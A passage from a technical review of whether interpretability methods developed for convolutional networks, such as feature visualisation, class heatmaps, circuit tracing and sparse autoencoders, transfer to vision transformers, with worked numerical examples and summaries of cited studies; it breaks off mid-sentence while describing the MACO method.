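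Even if universality holds and two networks contain the same features, a given tool could find them in only one. A separate argument for carrying the tools over is that they require little of a network. Activation maximisation, which was first used on networks without convolution, needs only a gradient. Finding the photographs that most activate a unit doesn't require a gradient, since a researcher can run the dataset through the network and sort the images by the unit's activation. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, agree that both methods should in principle work on any architecture.

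Ghiasi and colleagues apply this argument to vision transformers. They hold that feature visualisation succeeds there "if properly applied to the correct representations", by which they mean the expanded vectors inside the feed-forward layer. This risks circular reasoning, since researchers who call a layer correct because its pictures look good can blame every failure on a wrong choice of layer. But Ghiasi and colleagues also offer a reason that doesn't depend on the pictures. They hypothesise that the ordinary patch vectors mix features together because they pack a great deal of information into few numbers, whereas the expanded vectors have room to keep features apart.

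### The tools were fitted to convolutional networks

The opposing case is that each inductive bias of a convolutional network gives the tools something they rely on.

Because a convolutional network shares weights across positions, a channel detects the same feature everywhere in the image. Olah and Satyanarayan picture a layer's output as a cube, with image positions along two sides and channels along the third. A layer with a 14 by 14 grid of positions and 512 channels produces 100,352 activations, but 512 pictures, one per channel, are enough to label them all. A ViT keeps most of this advantage, since its feed-forward layer applies the same weights to every patch. But the patch vectors also carry position embeddings, so a unit can respond to a texture only in the upper half of the image. In an MLP-Mixer, the layers that mix information across patches lose the advantage because they have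 a separate weight for each patch.

Locality limits which pixels can affect a unit. After two layers of three-by-three filters, a unit depends on 25 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Researchers can crop each top-activating photograph to those 25 pixels because no others affected the unit. In a ViT, all 50,176 pixels can affect a unit in the first block. The difference matters because features rarely occur alone. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects feathers. Its top photographs would probably show whole birds, and a viewer couldn't tell whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beak or the blue sky. Cropping the photographs rules out some of these explanations.

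This argument is strongest for early layers, because a late unit in a convolutional network may depend on most of the image too. Training also gives a ViT some locality. Ghiasi and colleagues found that patch vectors kept information about their own part of the image until the last block.

Pooling links the channel maps to the decision. Many convolutional networks, including GoogLeNet and ResNets, end by averaging each channel over all positions and multiplying the averages by one weight per class. Leaving out a constant, the score for a class is

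S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σ Aₖ(i, j) = (1/Z) Σ [ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j) ],

where Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of channel k at row i and column j, Z is the number of positions and wₖ is the weight of channel k for that class. The unlabelled sums run over all positions. The term in square brackets is the contribution of one position, so plotting it gives a heatmap whose average is exactly the score. Take two channels on a two-by-two grid:

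```
channel 1   channel 2   heatmap for "dog"
(weight 2)  (weight -1)
4  0        0  0        8  0
0  0        0  2        0 -2
```

The channels' averages are 1 and 0.5, so the score is 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. The heatmap's average is (8 − 2) / 4, which is also 1.5.

In a standard ViT, image patches reach the classifier only through the class token, via attention and further non-linear layers, so the class score is not a weighted sum of patch maps. Nishankar and colleagues therefore say that the class token and the softmax violate the assumption behind Grad-CAM and related methods. AlexNet also violates it, because fully connected layers separate its last channel maps from its class scores. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on a network's final layers, and many convolutional networks have final layers that satisfy it.

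Besides these biases, researchers studying convolutional networks had a large body of earlier knowledge to draw on. They borrowed a vocabulary of edges, orientations and receptive fields from neuroscience, along with several of the tests they used on the curve detectors. Olah and colleagues also thank neuroscientists for passing on lessons about methodological mistakes. There is no comparable body of experiments for parts of a transformer such as query vectors. Knowledge about photographs should transfer more easily. For example, broad patterns in the images are stronger than fine ones, whichever network processes them.

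Researchers also spent years tuning the tools, mostly on a single network. Feature visualisation has two especially important settings, the number of optimisation steps and the weight of the diversity term, and researchers had chosen both for GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues found that these values did not generalise well to other models. The best values depended on the network and the layer, and in extreme cases differed between two units in the same layer.

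They solved this by searching for the settings separately for each unit. They ran the optimiser for at least 2,500 steps and stopped once the gradients were no longer shrinking. They started the weight of the diversity term at 1 and kept multiplying it by ten until the images excited the unit less than the strongest photographs did. They then narrowed the range in six steps to find the largest weight that still worked. One batch of images took between 2 and 90 minutes on a graphics card. Every network for which they made such images was convolutional, so the published settings had been fitted to something narrower than convolutional networks in general. They report that the existing method did not give coherent images when applied to the feed-forward layers of ViTs, so new settings alone may not be enough there.

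The choice of GoogLeNet also raises the possibility of selection bias. Olah and Satyanarayan used it for their demonstrations because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", though they did not know why. They also had to correct for its max pooling, which sends the whole gradient back to the largest input in each block and made their heatmaps noisy. They instead divided the gradient among the inputs in proportion to their activations. In a block holding 0, 2, 0 and 1, a gradient of 3 would ordinarily go entirely to the input of 2. With their correction, the input of 2 receives 2 and the input of 1 receives 1. A network without max pooling doesn't need this correction but may need others.

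It is unclear whether GoogLeNet is unusually easy to interpret. MIT CSAIL ranks ResNet and VGG above it for interpretability, and only AlexNet below it, on the Network Dissection project's website. This ranking weakens the idea that the tools seemed to work well because they were used on one unusually interpretable network. But all four networks are convolutional, so the tools may still have seemed to work well because convolutional networks in general are easier to interpret.

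A milder form of this view is that researchers can keep the same aim but need to rebuild the tools. Olah wrote in 2023 that superposition had made structures like those in vision models much harder to find in language models. He expected researchers to find many similar structures there if they could undo the superposition first. Researchers have already built some replacement tools for vision transformers, including attribution methods that trace information through the attention tables. If these work, they show that people can interpret a transformer, but not that the older tools would have been enough.

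### The tools were never as reliable as they looked

Both preceding views assume that the tools worked on convolutional networks. Zimmermann and colleagues give reasons to question this. By their account, researchers refined feature visualisation to produce the best-looking images, and nobody measured how well the images helped people understand a unit until years later. In two 2021 experiments they cite, one led by Judy Borowski and the other by Zimmermann, synthetic images helped people predict what would excite a convolutional network's units, but no more than ordinary photographs did. They also cite Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that feature visualisations can mislead. Nor was the concern new, since they cite Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, who asked in 2020 for hypotheses that an experiment could refute, as well as explanations that look convincing.

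The people who built the tools had noticed weaknesses too. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes the images for GoogLeNet's layer 5b, near the end of the network, as "mostly nonsensical collages". Viewers could still identify some subjects, but usually only by using several diverse images and real photographs. The method therefore worked poorly near the output even in the network on which researchers had tuned it. When Olah and Satyanarayan announced their 2018 article, they said the previous year's pictures had not shown how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice. The article itself says there is reason to think none of the existing attribution methods is quite right.

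Researchers can also mislead themselves with methods that don't use pictures. Olah gives the example of looking for a dog-head detector with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations. The probe may succeed in a layer that has detectors only for snouts, fur and eyes, because together these predict a dog's head very well. The researcher would then report a feature that the layer doesn't yet contain. Olah recommends working upwards from small circuits, where claims are easier to check.

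None of these researchers concludes that the tools are worthless. Participants in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment did better than chance, which the researchers take as a sign that studying single units isn't entirely misguided. But the doubts change how to interpret a failure on a new architecture. Suppose people shown explanations of a ViT's units choose correctly between two images 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. If they also score 60 per cent on a ResNet, the tool is probably weak in general. If they score 80 per cent on the ResNet, something about the ViT or its training is the more likely cause. Without the ResNet result, either explanation is possible. The same caution applies to successes, since a recognisable picture from a transformer is no better evidence than one from GoogLeNet.

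### The questions on which the views differ

Each view leads to different expectations about seven questions.

| Question | The tools carry over | The tools fit convolution | The tools were always weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do other architectures learn the same features? | Largely yes | Perhaps, but stored differently | Some apparent matches are only correlations |
| What is the right unit to study? | A readable unit exists in every network | Channels are unusually easy to read | Single channels were already a poor choice |
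| Can optimisation still produce a telling image? | Yes, in the right layer | Only after a redesign | Images can mislead on any network |
| Do heatmaps still explain decisions? | The best methods stay the best | The ranking changes with the architecture | Many are unfaithful everywhere |
| Can researchers still trace the wiring? | Yes, similar circuits recur | Attention removes the fixed grids of weights | Hand-traced circuits were always incomplete |
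| Do the tools help people? | About equally on all designs | More on convolutional networks | Little on any design |
| Does distance from biology matter? | Not much | Yes, where a design drops a useful bias | Not much |

It is easy to confuse which features a network represents with what its individual units respond to. Suppose a layer has two units. In one network, an edge produces the activations (1, 0) and a patch of red produces (0, 1). In another, the same inputs produce (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, 0.7). Both networks represent edges and red equally well, but the second unit of the second network responds to either one, so a picture of what activates it would mix the two.

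The activations of the second network are those of the first rotated by 45 degrees. If R is the rotation, h the activations and W the weights that read them, then h′ = R h and W′ = W Rᵀ give

W′ h′ = W Rᵀ R h = W h.

Two networks can produce identical output even if all their weights differ, because one network's internal features can be a rotated version of the other's. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes, based on evidence from small language models, that networks trained from different random starts share features in this way. It predicts that tools based on activations will transfer better than tools based on weights, once researchers have found the rotation that aligns the networks. If the same holds for vision transformers, heatmaps and visualisations of learned directions are more likely to carry over than hand-traced circuits.

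Olah and colleagues allowed for such a result by defining a feature as a direction, which need not match a single neuron. In convolutional networks, features often do match single neurons, as Network Dissection indicated by comparing neurons with random directions. One likely reason is that these networks set negative values to zero separately for each neuron, so a rotation before that step changes the result. No such step applies directly to a transformer's residual stream, so there is less reason to expect its individual numbers to line up with features.

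Attention also makes circuits harder to trace. *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022) named the complex mixing of tokens in every block as the main obstacle to interpreting vision transformers, and said that the relevance methods of the time relied on simplistic assumptions. The curve circuit was readable because its weights formed fixed grids. Attention weights change with each image, so a researcher has to explain how the network produces them as well as what information they pass between tokens.

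The arguments about biology are the least developed, and much of the discussion has taken place in online forums without experiments. *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor*, a 2021 post, predicts that systems which redesign themselves will replace architectures designed by people, and that interpretability will then fail. In the comments, its author called this something of a worst case and added that interpretability would be promising if the systems ended up brain-like. The author argued that brains keep related functions in separate regions because short connections save wiring, and that networks simulated on ordinary computers don't face this pressure. A commenter replied that researchers could adapt most current tools, including feature visualisation and gradient-based attribution.

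*The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, another forum post, goes further and claims that the brain is easier to interpret than a modern network of the same size. It partly blames dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off some units at each step. A network that kept each concept in a single unit would lose some concepts every time, so it learns to spread them out. But people can train either a convolutional network or a transformer with dropout, so this argument gives no reason to expect the tools to work on one and fail on the other. Likeness to the brain also doesn't explain all of the tools' success, since feature visualisation and many heatmaps depend on gradients, and neuroscientists have no equivalent for a living brain.

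## Do other architectures learn the same features, and do single neurons hold them?

A network can represent a feature without having a neuron dedicated to it, so a vision transformer could learn the same curve features as InceptionV1 even if no neuron in the transformer responds only to curves. Evidence that features recur across architectures therefore doesn't show whether single neurons hold them.

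### Comparing whole layers

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared four ViTs with two ResNets using a similarity score called centred kernel alignment (CKA). They showed the same images to both kinds of network. For each layer, the method builds a table K in which K(i, j) measures how alike the layer's activations are for images i and j. After centring the tables on zero, the score for two layers with tables K and L is

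CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √( Σ K(i, j)² · Σ L(i, j)² ).

The score is 1 when two layers agree completely about which images are alike, even if the layers have different numbers of units.

Early and late layers differed clearly in the ResNets but were much more alike in the ViTs. The lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT's, and the upper half resembled the next third. The last third of the ViT's layers were less similar to every part of the ResNet, probably because they mainly work on the class token.

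Part of the difference comes from how far across the image the attention heads attend. Raghu and colleagues grouped the heads in the first block by this distance and found that the shorter it was, the more the heads' activations resembled those of early ResNet layers. The larger ViTs learned heads that attend to nearby patches when trained on 300 million images, but not when trained on ImageNet alone. A ViT's similarity to a convolutional network therefore depends on its training data as well as its design.

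A CKA score gives no evidence about single neurons. It is 1 whenever one layer's activations are a rotated copy of another's, even if no neuron in the first layer matches any neuron in the second.

Researchers have also recently questioned what such scores show about whole layers, often in response to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. This 2024 proposal by Minyoung Huh and colleagues holds that increasingly capable networks come to represent the world in the same way, whatever their architecture or type of data. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that wide layers can score highly by chance. For random, unrelated activations of width d, measured on n images, uncorrected CKA is about d / (n + d). With a width of 768 and 1,000 images, that is 0.43. Reporting only the best-matching pair of layers inflates the result further, because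 deeper networks have more pairs to choose from.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling one network's images, so that the two networks' activations no longer corresponded, and recalculating the score each time. They counted a real score as zero unless it exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones. After this correction, the apparent convergence in CKA and similar global scores largely disappeared. Items' nearest neighbours still matched across networks, but the distances between those neighbours did not. This criticism applies less to Raghu and colleagues' comparison, because they used a bias-corrected version of CKA and showed every pair of layers.

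*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also argues that networks share structure but not exact geometry. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) finds that four studies of convergence used different criteria and reached conflicting conclusions about the same models. One of the four reports that agreement between vision and language models falls sharply on larger test sets if the number of neighbours stays fixed, but holds steady if that number grows with the set.

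Much of this dispute concerns comparisons between image and text networks. The 2026 comparison of 64 ImageNet networks is closer to the question here, and it found that shared representations are not tied to one class of architecture. But two networks can group photographs in the same way even if neither has a unit that represents the group.

### Matching units across networks

In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Amil Dravid and colleagues looked directly for matching units in three ResNets, two vision transformers and three image generators. They used a generator to produce 1,600 images and mapped where every unit responded in each image. After enlarging the maps to a common size, they correlated each of the generator's units with each unit in the other networks. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. They typically found about 50 shared concepts, including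 object parts, colours, outlines and shading.

Fifty is a small number for networks with thousands of units, but the test is strict and may find no match when one network keeps a feature in a single unit and another spreads it across several. The count could also be too high because, as Olah and colleagues had warned, two correlated units may not detect the same thing.

Dorszewski and colleagues labelled the neurons of a ResNet50 as well as those of the four ViTs described earlier. For each neuron, a program examined the images that activated it most and used CLIP to choose the best-fitting word from a list of 20,000. The ResNet showed the same progression from colours through textures to objects, but in the middle layers it had more neurons for textures, while the ViTs had more for objects and natural things.

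The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers kept only units whose labels fit better than their layer's average, which left about 320 of the 768 in each ViT layer. This rule selects a similar share of units from every network, so it would hide a difference in how many are interpretable. The networks also had different training data, and the ResNet was trained only on the smaller version of ImageNet.

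### Curves, corners and positions in three vision transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger set of hand-labelled features, drawn from three ViTs: one trained on labelled images, CLIP, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of each layer and labelled 200 of the features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all. Features for simple properties such as colours and lines dominated the early layers, and features for objects and their parts became more common in later ones. One feature in the middle of the supervised ViT responded to the foreheads of many different animals.

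The second layer of this ViT contained curve detectors. Kim and colleagues repeated one of the tests used on InceptionV1, plotting each detector's response against the angle of a curve. Each detector responded at its own angle, and together they covered all angles. The ten curve units in InceptionV1 had left gaps, but those were single units, whereas the ViT detectors were learned directions. Learned directions later filled some of the gaps in InceptionV1 too, so the comparison doesn't show that the ViT represents curves more completely. There is also less evidence for each ViT detector than for the InceptionV1 detectors, which researchers checked with a combination of tests.

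Some of the ViT's features behaved in ways that a convolutional design discourages. A first-layer detector for L-shaped corners responded only when the corner lay well within the patch grid, and failed when the same corner was split across several patches. "Corner detector" is a fair label for both this feature and its convolutional counterpart, but a convolutional filter can respond to the corner in either place.

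Kim and colleagues also found position detectors, which arise from the position embeddings. In early layers, these features respond to particular rows, columns or patches, almost regardless of the image's content. In deeper layers, their patterns become more diffuse, probably because attention mixes information from different positions. Together, the detectors covered the whole image. Transformer language models have similar detectors for positions in a text, so the ViT shares some features with convolutional networks and others with language models.

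These results are evidence that simple features, and the general progression from colours to objects, recur across architectures. They are weaker evidence that whole sets of features match, because the researchers knew the earlier findings about convolutional networks and looked specifically for curve detectors.

### How superposition mixes features

A small example shows how superposition lets a layer store more features than it has numbers. Suppose a layer has two numbers and represents three features as directions 120 degrees apart:

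```
feature A   ( 1.0,  0.00)
feature B   (-0.5,  0.87)
feature C   (-0.5, -0.87)
```

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying the two activations by the feature's coordinates, adding the products and replacing a negative result with zero. If only A is present, the sums for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0. The layer can therefore recover any one of the three features without error when it appears alone. If A and B appear together, the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the layer detects both at half strength. If all three appear, the activations cancel out and the layer detects none of them.

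The individual numbers are also hard to interpret because neither has a single meaning, although the layer represents all three features in an orderly way. The first number is high for A and low for B or C, and the second separates B from C but is zero for A.

The example does not depend on attention or convolution. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes units in both convolutional networks and transformers as often polysemantic. Kim and colleagues describe ViTs as more polysemantic than convolutional networks, but their experiments do not test this. Tests in which people interpret units from both kinds of network address that claim more directly.

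### Why a residual stream has no preferred axes

Single numbers in a transformer can be hard to interpret even without superposition. Take a patch whose residual stream has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and a later layer that reads them with weights W = (3, −1). The result is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. Now rotate the activations by about 53 degrees with the matrix R:

```
R =  0.6  -0.8
     0.8   0.6
```

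The activations become R h = (0.4, 2.2). If the reading weights rotate as well, they become W Rᵀ = (2.6, 1.8), and the result is

2.6 × 0.4 + 1.8 × 2.2 = 1.04 + 3.96 = 5.

The output stays the same even though every coordinate has changed. This also holds for the full network, because its layers add vectors to the residual stream and read from it by multiplying by matrices. However, a ViT rescales each vector before reading it, which includes subtracting the average of the coordinates. The subtraction singles out one direction, but a stream of 768 numbers can still be rotated freely in the other 767 dimensions.

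Because of this freedom, the residual stream has no preferred axes, although training could still happen to align some features with single coordinates. The units that Dorszewski and colleagues labelled were outputs that the feed-forward layers add to the stream, and some had reasonably clear labels.

Inside the feed-forward layer, the non-linear function acts on each number separately and so blocks free rotation, as in a convolutional network. Suppose two of the expanded numbers are (2, −1) and the function replaces negative values with zero. The result is (2, 0), and the weights (3, −1) turn it into 6. Rotating before the function gives R (2, −1) = (2, 1). Neither value is negative, so the function changes nothing, and the rotated weights give

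2.6 × 2 + 1.8 × 1 = 7.

This time the rotation changes the output. Swapping two neurons would have no effect, but mixing them generally would, so these coordinates are preferred axes. ViTs usually apply a smoother function than this one, but the same reasoning holds.

This gives a second reason to apply feature visualisation to the expanded vectors, besides the extra dimensions that Ghiasi and colleagues pointed to. It is also consistent with *Rosetta Neurons*, which matched units after the non-linear function because their activation maps were more distinct there.

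### How many feed-forward neurons hold one feature

Preferred axes make it possible for a neuron to hold a single feature, but superposition can still mix several features in one neuron. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, measured how the balance between single-feature and mixed neurons changes with size across networks of 80 million to 5 billion parameters. They compared ViTs with transformer image generators, using 50,000 generated images, and called two neurons a match if each was the other's closest counterpart.

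The number of matched neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the share of neurons that match falls to about 40 per cent of what it was. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend, so the matching procedure alone does not explain the result.

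Dravid and colleagues explain the slow growth as a consequence of limited space. They rank features by importance and assume that importance falls off as r^−β, where r is a feature's rank and β is greater than 1. The isolation s(r) measures how far a feature dominates its best neuron compared with the other features mixed into it. They treat the network as if it maximised

Σ r^−β log(1 + s(r)), subject to Σ s(r) ≤ κN,

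where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a clean feature still cleaner brings little benefit. At the optimum, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any, which gives

s(r) = (r₀ / r)^β − 1

up to a cut-off rank r₀, and zero beyond it. Adding up the isolation shows that the budget κN must grow roughly as r₀^β. The cut-off therefore grows only as N^(1/β), more slowly than the network. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of β between 2 and about 1.4.

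Because β is free to vary, the model could fit any exponent below 1, so the fit alone is weak support. The model also predicts that, as networks grow, matched neurons will come closer to representing a single property each, while the rest will mix more properties together. To test this, Dravid and colleagues showed the language model GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether one visual property explained them all. As network size increased, the proportion of neurons judged to represent a single property rose among matched neurons and fell among the others. To check GPT-5.4's reliability, they had it predict which of ten unseen images would activate a neuron. It was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

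Unlike the other model families, Meta's DINOv3 showed no steady growth in matches, perhaps because its training adds constraints on the network's intermediate layers. The study tested only transformers, so its results do not show whether convolutional networks hold a larger share of features in single neurons. For transformers, the results suggest that examining individual neurons in a larger model will reveal a greater number of clear features but explain a smaller part of the model.

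### How a TopK sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns the directions of features from a large number of recorded activations. The TopK version, which Kim and colleagues used, takes an activation vector x and calculates

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The vector b is a learned offset. The matrix W_enc gives each feature a score, and there are usually many more features than coordinates in x. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ rebuilds the activations as a sum of at most k directions. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to make ‖x − x̂‖² small.

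The example of three features in two numbers shows why this can undo superposition. Let the columns of W_dec be the directions of A, B and C, let W_enc be its transpose, and set b to zero and k to 1. An image containing feature B at strength 2 produces the activations (−1, 1.74), which give scores of about −1, 2 and −1 for A, B and C. TopK keeps only the 2, so the autoencoder represents two mixed numbers as one feature with a clear meaning. Multiplying the 2 by B's direction recovers (−1, 1.74).

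This method does not need the residual stream to have preferred axes. If someone rotates the residual stream, rotating the autoencoder's matrices and offset in the same way gives exactly the same features. The autoencoder's feature scores have their own preferred axes, because the TopK step treats each score separately.

An older way to force sparsity is to replace negative scores with zero and add a penalty, λ Σ |z|, to the training error. The penalty also shrinks the scores that remain, whereas TopK fixes the number of active features. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) traces the idea, which predates transformers, to 2013, when Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey used autoencoders that kept only the k largest values to improve image representations. Researchers later applied sparse autoencoders to language models and then brought them back to vision.

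The researcher has to choose k and the number of features. Kim and colleagues found no agreed values for ViTs, so they tried a range and selected autoencoders that explained more than 85 per cent of the variation in the activations. The rest may still contain information the network uses.

### A blind comparison of features and neurons

Kim and colleagues then tested whether the learned features were easier to interpret than raw neurons. For each layer they prepared 640 visualisations, randomly chosen from features and neurons, and hid which was which. Raters scored each as interpretable (1), maybe interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0), and gave a short explanation. Because the authors might have recognised patterns from their own work, 16 people from outside the field also took part. Both groups rated features as clearly more interpretable than neurons in every layer.

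The blind design makes this stronger evidence than a selection of attractive examples. But the autoencoders worked on the residual stream, so the neurons in the comparison appear to be the stream's own coordinates. Because the stream has no preferred axes, these coordinates had little chance of doing well. Neurons inside the feed-forward layer, where a non-linear function acts on each number, would have been harder to beat.

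Ratings were higher in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. Some middle-layer features responded to things that took the raters considerable effort to recognise, such as the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene.

### Objections to sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders that start from different random weights can learn different features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose titled "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features". If the features change from run to run, a researcher can't assume that any one of them is a natural part of the network.

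How serious this is depends on how the features differ. Suppose a network represents the orientation of a curve as a point on a circle, and an autoencoder has eight directions to describe it. One run might place them at 0, 45, 90 degrees and so on, and another might start at 22.5 degrees with the same spacing. Both runs would describe the circle equally well, but no direction in one would exactly match a direction in the other. A claim about "the 45-degree detector" would hold only for the first run, but the claim that the detectors together cover all angles would hold for both. A feature in one run with no close match in the other would be more worrying.

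*Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) cites two attempts to fix the instability in vision models. One aims for more stable sets of features, and the other for a single set shared by several models. A shared set would make architectures easier to compare, because researchers would not have to match separately trained sets afterwards.

Sparsity can also distort features. Every poodle is a dog, so an autoencoder that limits the number of active features can activate "poodle" and leave "dog" at zero. The "dog" feature then excludes poodles, although its label doesn't say so. This problem is called absorption. A larger autoencoder may also split "dog" into many breeds. Low reconstruction error does not show which level of detail the network uses, so researchers have to check by changing features and observing the effect on the output.

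A readable feature might also come from the photographs rather than from anything the network has learned, because even random weights pass on some information about edges and colours. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) cites a paper titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". Researchers can check whether a feature depends on training by running the same analysis on an untrained network, as Dravid and colleagues did when they matched neurons. Random weights more plausibly explain a colour feature than one that responds to the foreheads of different animals.

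The way researchers present a feature affects its label too. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* warns that top-activating images work well only for features confined to one part of an image. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim and colleagues found that also showing the most strongly activated patch and the class made features much easier to interpret. Some early-layer features had seemed meaningless until they looked at single patches. They acknowledge that labelling by hand is subjective and can miss subtle concepts, although they grouped similar features and checked each other's labels.

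Choosing a label also means choosing a level of description. Sonia Joseph, who leads an open-source project for interpreting vision models, points out in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* that a yellow patch on a goldfinch might represent "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". Similarly, a unit that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning if the category is mammals and two if the categories are species.

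A commenter on Joseph's post objected that researchers call a feature interpretable mainly when it matches a concept people already have. A network may rely on useful visual categories that nobody has named, and researchers would count these as failures of interpretation. Joseph largely agreed, and suggested that models trained without text, such as DINO, may learn categories that language doesn't have. Matching neurons by their activations avoids the problem because it needs no labels. In Kim and colleagues' study, raters may have scored middle layers lower partly because they lacked words for what those layers detect. The advantage of features over neurons is harder to explain this way, because the raters had the same vocabulary for both.

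## Can an image still be synthesised that shows what a unit responds to?

The method that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert tuned for GoogLeNet in 2017 tends to produce images full of fine noise when applied to vision transformers. Researchers have tried three main changes: applying the method to a different layer, keeping the amount of fine detail in the image fixed, and matching the network's internal response to the image with its response to real photographs. The images became much easier to recognise, but the photographs also added information that does not come from the unit.

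A ViT's first layer is linear, so its weights can be displayed as images without modifying the method. Dosovitskiy and colleagues displayed the main patterns shared by all the filters, which looked like plausible building blocks for the fine structure within a patch. For later layers, the image must be synthesised by optimisation.

### Choosing the layer

Ghiasi and colleagues began by finding a ViT's equivalent of a channel. Taking the number at the same place i in every patch's vector gives one value per patch, much like a channel's map of responses. Their objective is the sum of these values,

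L(x) = Σ f(p),

where f(p) is the value for patch p. They then searched for

x* = argmax Σ [ L(aₖ(x)) − λ TV(aₖ(x)) ],

where TV is the total variation penalty and a₁ to a₈ are random alterations of the image. Each alteration shifts the image by up to 32 pixels, changes the strength and balance of its colours, and adds noise to every pixel. The noise starts strong and fades to nothing over the 400 steps. A pattern has to excite the unit in all eight copies to gain much from a step, which works against patterns that depend on exact colours or alignment.

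Image synthesis produced recognisable images for the feed-forward layer of a ViT-Base, but noise for its keys, queries and values. For the vectors that enter the attention layers, it produced roughly meaningful images in early blocks but not in deep ones. The image synthesised for one feed-forward unit resembled gravel. The photograph that activated this unit most strongly showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the unit was active on the image patches showing the road but not on those showing the lizard.

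Ghiasi and colleagues repeated the synthesis on 38 models, including Swin transformers and hybrids with convolutional features. They presented galleries of images, but did not score them or test them on people. Zimmermann and colleagues later failed to get coherent images from the same kind of layer, possibly because they used different settings or a different standard for coherence. The galleries show that the method can work on many transformer designs, but not what share of units it works for.

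Real photographs also showed that some of the synthetic images were misleading. For one unit in CLIP, the optimiser produced an image of a crowd of people, but the photographs that activated the unit most strongly showed many copies of all sorts of objects. The unit apparently responded to repetition in general, including crowds.

Ghiasi and colleagues noticed that images synthesised from ViTs had better backgrounds than those from convolutional networks, so they tested whether ViTs make more use of backgrounds. When they masked the main object in ImageNet photographs, a ViT-Base had a normalised top-5 accuracy of 31.6 per cent, against 18.7 for a ResNet-50. The ViT also did better with the background masked, at 95.6 per cent against 89.7. The masks were rectangles, so some background remained around each object in the second test.

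*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) uses a similar objective on three convolutional networks and a ViT-Base, but takes its units from each layer's hidden states. These units appear to be coordinates of the residual stream, which has no preferred axes, so a single coordinate may not mean anything.

### Patches keep their place until the last block

Summing a unit's activation over all patches makes most sense if each patch vector still describes its own part of the image. In the ViT that Ghiasi and colleagues studied, the patch vectors do this until the last block. One unit in the middle of the network was active only on the grass and snow around a wolf, whereas a unit in the last block that responded to shopping carts was active almost evenly across the picture.

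The researchers tested whether the last block spreads information across all patches by applying the classifier that normally reads the class token to single patches, without retraining it. The table also includes their experiment that kept the class token separate from the patches until the last block.

| What the classifier reads after the last block | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Top-5 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
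| Class token, ordinary network | 84.20 | 97.16 |
| Class token, kept apart until the last block | 78.61 | 94.18 |
| One patch, averaged over all positions | 75.75 | 90.99 |
| One patch, at the best position | 80.16 | 95.65 |

One patch is usually enough to classify the whole photograph. Ghiasi and colleagues compare the ViT's last block to the average pooling at the end of many convolutional networks, though the ViT learns to do this. The patches can't be fully interchangeable, since accuracy depends on which one the classifier uses. In earlier blocks, a unit's activation map can therefore show where a feature is in the image, but in the last block it gives little information about location.

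### MACO: fixing the amount of fine detail

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, measured the noise that the 2017 method leaves in images synthesised for a ViT. They synthesised ten images for each of ImageNet's thousand classes and used a Fourier transform to find the average strength of each frequency. The synthetic images had far more energy in the high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. Older convolutional networks such as VGG did not show this effect.

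The 2017 method makes coarse patterns easier to change than fine ones, but it doesn't limit how strong the fine ones can become. Fel and colleagues suggest that this is too weak a constraint for very deep networks, no matter how many random shifts and rotations a researcher adds. They report failures on a modern ResNet as well as on ViTs, so the lack of convolution can't fully explain the problem. Ghiasi and colleagues found that filtering fine detail out of test images reduced accuracy less for ViTs than for ResNets, so the noise in synthesised images doesn't mean that ViTs depend on fine detail in ordinary photographs.

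Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave. A Fourier transform gives each wave a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which sets where its peaks fall. MACO sets r to the average over real photographs and optimises only the phases:

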